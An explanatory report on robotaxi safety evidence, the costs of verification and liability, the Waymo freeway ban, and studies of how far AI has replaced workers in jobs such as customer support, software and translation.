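The three main safety comparisons all favour Waymo's cars, but they measure different things. Waymo compares its own crash reports with police records. In the IIHS study *Rise of the machines* (2026), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger read the reports that companies must file with the federal government and judged which crashes an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. In *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?*, a study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re, Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues counted insurance claims by other people against the car.

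| | Waymo | Teoh and colleagues | Di Lillo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | About 50 million, 2021 to 2024 | 25.3 million |
| All crashes or property claims, compared with human drivers | Not the main measure | 68% fewer crashes | 88% fewer property damage claims |
| Injuries, compared with human drivers | 82% fewer injury crashes | 81% fewer injury crashes | 92% fewer injury claims |

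Waymo has an interest in the result, and it adjusts the human figures because people don't report about 32% of injury crashes. Without that adjustment, its cars would still have 74% fewer injury crashes. Teoh and colleagues are more independent, though they rely on Waymo for its mileage. They found a reduction of only 35% in San Francisco, where Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. The two analyses count different crashes, and Waymo adjusts the human rate to the parts of the city where its cars drive, while Teoh and colleagues use the whole urban area.

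The claims study is the most useful for estimating liability because it counts crashes that led to liability claims. Waymo had nine property damage claims and two injury claims, against 78 and 26 expected for human drivers over the same distance. Two is a small number, but even seven injury claims would have been 73% fewer than expected. The reductions were almost as large when compared with human drivers in recent car models, at 86% for property damage claims and 90% for injury claims, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026).

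If an injury claim costs $100,000 and a property claim $10,000, Waymo's claims come to about 1 cent a mile, compared with 13 cents for human drivers. Removing the driver would then lower the cost of ordinary crash liability by about 12 cents a mile, which is more than the whole cost of remote help.

### How many miles it takes to prove safety

These results come from cars that were already carrying passengers. Proving the same thing before they carried anyone would have been much harder, because serious crashes are rare. By the rule for clean samples, showing with 95% confidence that a car has a given type of crash less often than human drivers do requires driving about three times the average distance between such crashes for humans, without having one.

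The next table uses Waymo's human benchmarks for injuries and a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles for deaths, from a 2016 study by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock at the research organisation RAND. The test fleet has 100 cars that each drive 100 miles a day with a safety driver who costs $25 an hour.

| To show fewer | Clean miles needed | Time with 100 test cars | Cost of safety drivers | Time at Waymo's pace in February 2026 |
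|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injury crashes | 0.8 million | 80 days | $1.3 million | 1.4 days |
| Serious injury crashes | 14 million | 4 years | $24 million | 25 days |
| Deaths | 275 million | 75 years | $458 million | 16 months |

A company with billions of dollars could pay the safety drivers, but it could not wait 75 years. A larger test fleet would shorten the testing, but the company would have to build thousands of cars before knowing whether it could use them. Each major software change also makes the earlier miles less relevant. In *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, makes a similar point about Waymo's current figures.

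Reimer also thinks driverless cars will have to be "magnitudes safer" than human drivers to expand. If regulators wanted proof that the cars caused a tenth as many deaths per mile, Waymo would need to drive 2.75 billion miles without causing a death. Even at its February pace, that would take 13 years.

Waymo started with a small service in one place before it had this kind of proof. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) acknowledged that 6.1 million miles were too few to draw conclusions about the most severe crashes. The company also relied on other evidence, such as simulations. The strongest statistical evidence came later, from passengers' trips. Regulators would have delayed the service by many years if they had required that evidence first.

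### How Waymo lost the freeways

Waymo began offering freeway trips in California in November 2025. It paused them nationwide in May 2026 after its cars drove into construction zones. It then changed its software and gradually resumed the trips from late July. But on 5 November, three cars entered a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame, Sataua reports. Another tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic in San Francisco.

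On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". The order applied only in California, but Waymo stopped driverless freeway rides everywhere. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Waymo's cars still carry passengers on city streets, and it still tests on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

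Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that they covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, because cars had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the recall notice lists at least eight entries into closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. An update on 6 November was meant to reduce the problem, but three cars drove into coned-off lanes a few days later. The news site The Machine Record reported that Waymo had released an update for the hand signals but was still developing a remedy for closed lanes.

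The DMV had good reason for its decision, even though Waymo says the recent freeway incidents involved no crashes or injuries. Both Waymo's benchmark and Teoh and colleagues' study exclude freeways, so the figure of 82% fewer injury crashes doesn't cover freeway driving. A car that drives into a work zone at freeway speed could kill several people, and the DMV had already seen one attempted fix fail.

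The case also illustrates the shared faults that worry insurers. If a taxi driver misreads a row of cones, a regulator can suspend that driver's licence, but Waymo's cars all use its driving software, so the DMV restricted the entire fleet. Shared software also makes the repair cheaper, because one good update can correct every car.

### Who answers for a crash

When a Waymo car causes a crash, the victim has an obvious company to sue, because Waymo runs both the software and the service. In most states the victim still has to prove negligence or a defect, but Waymo can't blame a driver of its own car, because the passenger wasn't driving. Since July 2026, California police have been able to send the manufacturer a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law.

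Losing permission to operate can cost a company far more than paying a victim. In October 2023, a driverless car from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. Cruise reportedly settled with her for $8 million to $12 million. California suspended Cruise's permits, partly because the state's Department of Motor Vehicles said the company had withheld information about the crash. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on the company.

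Tesla's driver-assistance system leaves more of the responsibility with the customer, who must watch the road and be ready to take over. Tesla therefore doesn't pay for supervision, but the quality of that supervision is uneven. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) warns that supervising such a system is monotonous and that many drivers trust it too much.

*Benavides v. Tesla* shows how a court may divide blame between a driver and a manufacturer. In 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla in Florida on Autopilot, an earlier version of the company's driver-assistance system, when he dropped his phone and reached for it. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo. In August 2025, a federal jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla owed about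 $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla. Tesla said it would appeal, and in February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict.

A $243 million verdict would be a serious cost even for a large fleet. Spread over all of Waymo's 271 million miles, it would come to 90 cents a mile, about half the per-mile cost of a driver averaging 15 miles an hour. The low claims figures are therefore reassuring only if verdicts this large stay very rare. Tesla now also runs its own taxi service in Austin, where it can't share the blame with a customer at the wheel.

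Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a company to take legal responsibility in advance for how an authorised vehicle drives itself. The Act generally protects anyone in the driver's seat from prosecution for the way the car drives while the system is on, though they must take over when the system issues a proper request. If the driver's seat is empty, a licensed operator oversees the journey. Authorised vehicles must be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

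Under an earlier British law, passed in 2018, the insurer pays the victim of a crash caused by a self-driving car, so the victim doesn't have to find the fault in the software. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was at fault. This may raise the number of successful claims, but it makes the cost easier to predict. The government planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027, so there is no evidence yet on whether it speeds up adoption.

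### Driverless trucks

Trucks could save more labour per vehicle, since US rules limit a driver to 11 hours at the wheel in a shift and software doesn't need rest. Aurora began hauling freight without a driver in Texas in spring 2025. Within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat because Paccar, which made the truck, asked for one, although Aurora said the system didn't need it.

Aurora's remote staff, some of whom are former test drivers with commercial licences, can advise a truck but can't drive it. If nobody answers a truck's request, it is designed to pull over safely, according to Interiano (2026) in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*. Aurora doesn't disclose how many trucks each remote worker covers.

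### What held driverless cars back

The vehicle adds more to the cost per mile than supervision does. At February's rate, Waymo's average car drives about 69,000 miles a year. If a car and its sensors cost $150,000 instead of $30,000 and last five years, the extra expense is 35 cents a mile, about three times the cost of remote help. Waymo also maps each city in detail before carrying passengers there, which costs more per trip when the fleet is small. But a driver paid $25 an hour costs $1.67 a mile, and the extra vehicle expense, remote help and ordinary claims together would cost less than a third as much.

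The cost of developing the software is harder to recover. On these assumptions, Waymo saves about $1.33 a mile before paying for cleaning and mapping, or $276 million a year at its February mileage. At that rate, a company that had spent $10 billion on development would need 36 years to earn it back. To recover the money sooner, it would have to expand much further, which requires cars that can drive in many more places and conditions.

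The limits of the technology probably explain most of the delay before 2020. Arizona put few legal obstacles in Waymo's way, yet the company took 11 years to open a driverless service to the public, and its cars drove only 74,000 driverless miles in Phoenix in 2020. In 2024, they drove 20.9 million there. Waymo's own safety checks caused some of the delay, but their effect is hard to separate from that of the technology's limits, because a company tests for longer when it keeps finding faults.

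Since then, proving safety has mattered most when Waymo has wanted to drive somewhere new or after something has gone wrong. This hasn't stopped the fleet from growing on city streets, from about 3,000 cars in February to 4,488 in November. On freeways, the immediate obstacle is that the cars can't reliably recognise a closed lane, and California will keep its restriction until Waymo shows that they can. The delay will be due to verification only if Waymo has a working fix and is waiting for the DMV to accept it.

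## Where AI has replaced workers so far

A driverless taxi visibly replaces a driver, but replacement in an office is harder to see because a firm may use AI instead of hiring another junior employee, without laying anyone off. Researchers therefore have to estimate the losses from layoff announcements, payroll records and surveys. If verification and liability costs determine how quickly AI replaces workers, the losses should be largest where mistakes do little harm, are quick to spot or are easy to reverse, even among tasks that models do equally well.

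### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

Economists at Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). That is about 5,000 a month, compared with nearly 160 million payroll jobs in the United States alone. The count leaves out firms that stopped hiring or didn't replace people who left. As of June, Goldman used a model to estimate a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in the industries that AI affects.

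Companies' explanations for layoffs are also unreliable. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted a record 38,579 planned cuts blamed on AI in May 2026, but only 1,265 in October. Neither the models nor the cost of checking them changed enough in five months to explain a 97% fall. A few large announcements can make up most of a month's total, and some companies may find it easier to blame AI than weak sales. Andy Challenger, of the firm, said in April that the money for these jobs is going to AI whether or not AI does the work. A company that cuts staff to pay for data centres may have no replacement for those workers.

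Goldman finds weaker employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some tech jobs. Marketing and graphic design fit the claim that verification and liability costs limit replacement, because a manager can judge a slogan or a poster in seconds and a bad one seldom does lasting harm. But models are also good at making slogans and posters, which could also explain the weaker employment in those fields. *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Goldman found the effects limited to a narrow set of industries in August, but that they were spreading to finance, telecoms and administrative services according to a memo circulating in late October.

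### Young workers in exposed jobs

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), the most closely watched payroll study, uses records from the payroll company ADP. The records cover 3.5 to 5 million full-time US workers a month, at firms that appear in every month from January 2021 to June 2026. The researchers rank occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could speed up, then track employment by age.

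Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others. Older workers showed no comparable gap. Firms mostly hired fewer young people instead of dismissing more of them.

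Even if AI caused the whole gap, the shortfall would be at most about 1.2% of all the jobs in the data. About 57% of this age group worked in the exposed jobs in 2022, and the group makes up less than a tenth of the workers in the data.

The losses are concentrated in occupations where people use the AI model Claude to automate tasks, handing them over instead of working through them with the model. Employment of young workers grew about 10 percentage points less in occupations where the share of conversations that automate tasks was one standard deviation higher. This fits the claim that verification costs limit replacement, since people presumably hand over a task more readily when they can easily check the result. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI may be taking over the "checkable" work that used to justify hiring juniors. But people also hand over more tasks when the model is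 better at them, and the study doesn't separate the two explanations.

The study doesn't establish that AI caused the gap. Education may explain part of it, since the difference between the most and least exposed fifths falls from 18 points to 9 when comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates. By 2024, the difference was 13 points in the ADP data but only 2 points in a national survey, and the survey result is consistent with no difference. In professional, information and financial services, however, both sources show a difference of more than 20 points.

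Danish data allow a more direct comparison, because they show which employers use AI. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024 and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. They covered 11 occupations exposed to AI, including customer support, software, accounting and law. Workers who used chatbots had the same earnings and hours as similar workers who didn't, and the estimates rule out average effects larger than 2%. Of the users who saved time, 85% spent some of it on other tasks in the same job.

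Employment weakened among young Danes in AI-exposed occupations, as it did in the United States. But employers who encouraged chatbot use didn't cut young workers' jobs any more than other employers did. This is strong evidence against AI as the cause, at least up to December 2024, when the records end. The comparison wouldn't show whether firms stopped hiring because they expected AI to do the work later. Agents that can work for hours on their own came after that period, and the US employment shortfall grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026.

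Other surveys also find little effect so far. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) found that early AI use had no detectable effect on whether European workers said technology had removed or added tasks. In US survey data, Anthropic found no significant rise in unemployment in the jobs that use Claude most. It also found that 22- to 25-year-olds had become about 14% less likely to start a new job in those occupations, although this result is barely significant.

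### What the studies measure about checking

None of these employment studies measures how long it takes to check AI's work or what a missed error costs. Humlum and Vestergaard come closest, because they asked chatbot users about new tasks. Most users reported none, but about 17% had taken on new tasks where the employer promoted the tools, compared with 8% elsewhere. These tasks included reviewing AI output, drafting content and fitting the tools into existing work.

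*Execution and Evaluation* (Gan, 2026) tests a closely related idea, that if AI lowers the cost of producing work but leaves judging scarce, jobs that consist mostly of producing should have started to fall behind after 2022. Gan had a language model score 19,265 descriptions of job tasks by whether the worker produces something or judges it, and compared its scores with the scores four people gave a sample of 200.

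White-collar jobs that involve more producing and less judging did grow more slowly, but they had done so since at least 2012. When producing made up 10 percentage points more of an occupation's work, the occupation grew about 1.4 percentage points less per year, both from 2022 to 2025 and from 2016 to 2019. Most of the difference was between broad families of occupations, not between similar jobs. The test is weak evidence against the claim because it could easily have missed a change in this growth gap of less than about 0.9 points a year. It also measures how much of a job consists of judging, not how much it costs to check AI's work.

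Gan also looked at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference where the numbers of submissions and reviews are public. Reviews have kept pace with submissions, at about four per paper since 2021, but they have become shorter since 2022 and reviewers less confident. The conference seems to have handled more papers by checking each one less thoroughly, much as some software teams have stopped reading every line of code.

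Anthropic compares what a language model could speed up with what people use Claude for at work. In computing and mathematical jobs, a model could at least double the speed of tasks that make up 94% of the work, but people's use of Claude covered only 33%. Anthropic lists human verification as one possible reason, along with legal constraints, software requirements and the limits of the models. It doesn't estimate how much each contributes. People may also use a competitor's model for some of the tasks not covered.

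The jobs at the top of Anthropic's list fit the claim fairly well, because mistakes in them are often easy to notice. Claude's use covers 75% of programmers' tasks and 67% of data entry clerks' tasks, with customer service representatives in between. Programmers can run tests, clerks can compare an entry with the original document, and customers who get a useless answer will usually ask again.

### Six occupations compared

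Machine translation seems to have slowed the growth of translation jobs, even though clients who can't read a language can't check a translation into it. Carl Benedikt Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes estimated in 2025 that the United States would have added about 28,000 more translation jobs between 2010 and 2023 without machine translation.

In the table below, the three middle columns are rough judgments. Only the last column reports data.

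| Occupation | Model ability | Ease of checking | Cost of a typical missed error | Observed change in jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer support | High on routine questions | Fairly easy, because customers complain | Usually low | Fewer young US workers; large cuts at some firms |
| Translation | High in common languages | Hard for a client who can't read the language | Low for a product page, high for a contract | About 28,000 fewer US jobs by 2023 |
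| Software | High | Easy with good tests | Low if the team can undo the change | Fewer young US workers |
| Bookkeeping | High on routine entries | Easy to compare with bank records | Moderate, and often correctable | No change in hours for Danish accountants using chatbots, to 2024 |
| Legal drafting | High on first drafts | Slow, because a clause may be missing | Often high | No change in hours for Danish legal professionals using chatbots, to 2024 |
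| Radiology | High on some scans | Slow, because a missed cancer may take years to appear | Very high | More US training places and higher pay |

Support and software fit the claim that AI first replaces workers whose mistakes are easy to find and correct, and so do law and radiology, where mistakes are harder to catch and AI has replaced fewer people. Bookkeeping mistakes are also easy to find and correct, so bookkeeping should be among the first jobs to go. But official US projections already had bookkeeping jobs declining before ChatGPT, which makes any effect of AI hard to pick out. In translation, AI has replaced people even though checking is hard, probably because a clumsy product description does little damage. The damage an error does may therefore matter more than how easy the error is to find.

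Six hand-picked occupations are not enough to show whether expensive mistakes limit replacement. Jobs where mistakes are expensive also tend to require a licence and involve more than the task AI can do, and either could help explain the contrast in the table. The Danish study found no significant effect in any of its occupations, including support and software, so the contrast depends largely on American evidence.

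### Customer support

Customer support has the most detailed record of companies replacing staff with AI and then changing their minds. In February 2024, the Swedish payments company Klarna said its AI assistant had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, which it compared to the work of 700 full-time agents. Customers resolved their problems in under two minutes, down from 11.

Nobody reviews each answer before the customer sees it. If the AI's answer is wrong, the customer comes back and has an 11-minute conversation with a person, which costs $3.67 at $20 an hour. A reviewer who caught the mistake would have had to do the same work, so the review would have saved nothing. Catalini and colleagues predict this kind of unverified deployment, but in this case it may well be efficient.

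The calculation changes if wrong answers drive customers away. Suppose one wrong answer in ten loses a customer worth $200. Each wrong answer then costs another $20 on average. A two-minute review that catches every mistake would pay for itself once more than about 3% of answers are wrong. A company that looks only at the cost per conversation won't notice this loss.

Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company had shrunk its staff by about 40%, partly because of AI and partly because of a hiring freeze, according to Sina's *瑞典金融科技公司Klarna：AI帮助公司员工人数缩减40%* (2026), which reposts an older report. In May 2025, he told Bloomberg that too much attention to cost had lowered the quality of service, and Klarna began recruiting again so that customers could always reach a person. IBTimes UK's *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire* (2026) also names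 Ford among the companies rehiring after AI fell short.

In July 2025, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing a voice bot that it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union said that calls were rising and that the bank was offering staff overtime to answer them. In August, the bank reversed its decision because of demand, admitted that it still needed the 45 people, and apologised.

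At Salesforce, the replacement has lasted longer. Chief executive Marc Benioff said in 2025 that AI agents had let the company cut its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000, and that customers were about as satisfied with the agents as with people. The company moved some of the staff to other jobs. Salesforce sells those agents, so it has an interest in reporting that they work well. In December 2025, The Information reported that the company was relying more on fixed rules because the models sometimes skipped instructions. Salesforce dealt with some of the errors by changing the software instead of rehiring people.

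Klarna reversed course because quality was poor, and the bank did so because it had misjudged the workload. Neither company said it rehired because checking was too expensive or because it feared lawsuits. These are only a few well-publicised cases, but they fit a narrower version of the claim. Employers can try AI in support jobs with little checking, learn within months whether it works, and hire people again if it doesn't.

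### Better models and the cost of checking them

The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI can complete paid freelance projects, such as animations, floor plans and data analysis, to a standard a client would accept. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

The projects took people about 29 hours on average. By the rule derived from GDPval, trying AI first at a success rate of 2.5% saved money only if a review took less than 44 minutes. At a success rate of 41.3%, it saves money if a review takes less than 12 hours.

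In 2025, the models weren't capable enough to replace workers on most of this work, almost regardless of what checking cost. Ability is still the larger obstacle on an average project. If a review takes three hours, halving the review time saves an hour and a half, while halving the failure rate saves about eight and a half hours of redoing work. Most of the employment data predate the models behind this jump, so they can't show its full effect on jobs.

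### Why firms hold back

In *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, Rost and Stephany (2026) asked managers at 1,435 German firms to imagine that they needed more capacity for entry-level work. Half read about standardised tasks, such as maintaining data, and the rest about tasks that need judgment, such as preparing individual recommendations. The managers then rated how likely they were to use AI instead of hiring someone, from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely).

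The average was 3.2 for standardised work and about half a point lower for complex work. Managers rated the importance of human review at 4.3 out of 5 for standardised work and only 0.15 higher for complex work. Wanting a person to check the output evidently didn't stop many of them from preferring AI to a new employee. The complex tasks were both harder for AI to do and harder to check, so the experiment can't show which difficulty made managers less willing to choose AI.

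Of the managers, 25% expected AI to reduce their hiring of experienced staff over the next two years, and 10% expected it to increase that hiring. For entry-level staff, the figures were 31% and 5.5%. Almost two thirds expected no effect on either group. These expectations count against the idea that experienced checkers are the scarce input, because firms should then expect to need more of them.

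Many employers haven't used AI enough to learn how much it costs to check its output. Lichtenberg reports that 25% of US workplaces use AI, compared with more than 60% in computing and publishing. Fear of mistakes may have kept some workplaces from trying it, but in earlier US Census Bureau surveys, the most common reason for not using AI was that it didn't apply to the business.

The best survey evidence that liability is an obstacle to adopting AI comes from 2020, before chatbots. In that survey, 43% of companies that planned to use AI but hadn't started named liability as an obstacle, making it the most common external obstacle for that group. The European Commission cited the survey when it proposed its AI Liability Directive in 2022. In a more recent survey by Jia and colleagues, companies were more likely to mention a shortage of talent or poor data than liability.

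Firms may also be waiting for a recession before cutting jobs that AI can do. Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*, reports that companies have historically delayed layoffs due to automation until downturns. If they are doing so again, some employers have already found AI good enough and cheap enough to check but haven't yet cut the jobs. Job losses would then rise sharply in a recession even if neither the models nor the law changed.

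### Changes in rules and prices

A better test would change the rules or the price of compute while keeping the models the same. The closest example is Utah's prescription pilot. Anthropic cites authorising drug refills as a task that a model could speed up but that Anthropic hadn't seen Claude perform. Once Utah relaxed its licensing rules, Doctronic's AI began recommending renewals. The rules had clearly been an obstacle, although doctors were still approving every renewal months later.

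By contrast, Aurora put an observer back in the driver's seat of its trucks just because the manufacturer asked. California's ban on Waymo's freeway trips also stopped AI from replacing drivers there, but the ban followed a fault in the cars, so it is weak evidence about the effect of oversight alone.

Insurance exclusions have spread since January 2026, but there is no sign that they have slowed AI adoption much. The share of US workplaces using AI is now 2.3 percentage points higher than firms had predicted six months earlier. This is weak evidence, because nobody knows how many policies contain an exclusion, and using AI isn't the same as replacing people with it.

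It is unclear whether falling token prices have led employers to replace more workers with AI. Prices halved during 2025, and the shortfall in young Americans' jobs widened over part of that period, but the models also improved, which could have contributed. US payrolls shrank by 6,000 in November 2026, when average token prices fell again, but the drop was far too small and too early to attribute to cheaper tokens.

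The EU's new product liability rules could provide a better test from 9 December 2026, because they cover injuries but not a company's purely financial losses. If liability discourages employers from replacing workers with AI, European hospitals should become slower to do so relative to European accounting firms, and by more than US hospitals do relative to US accounting firms.
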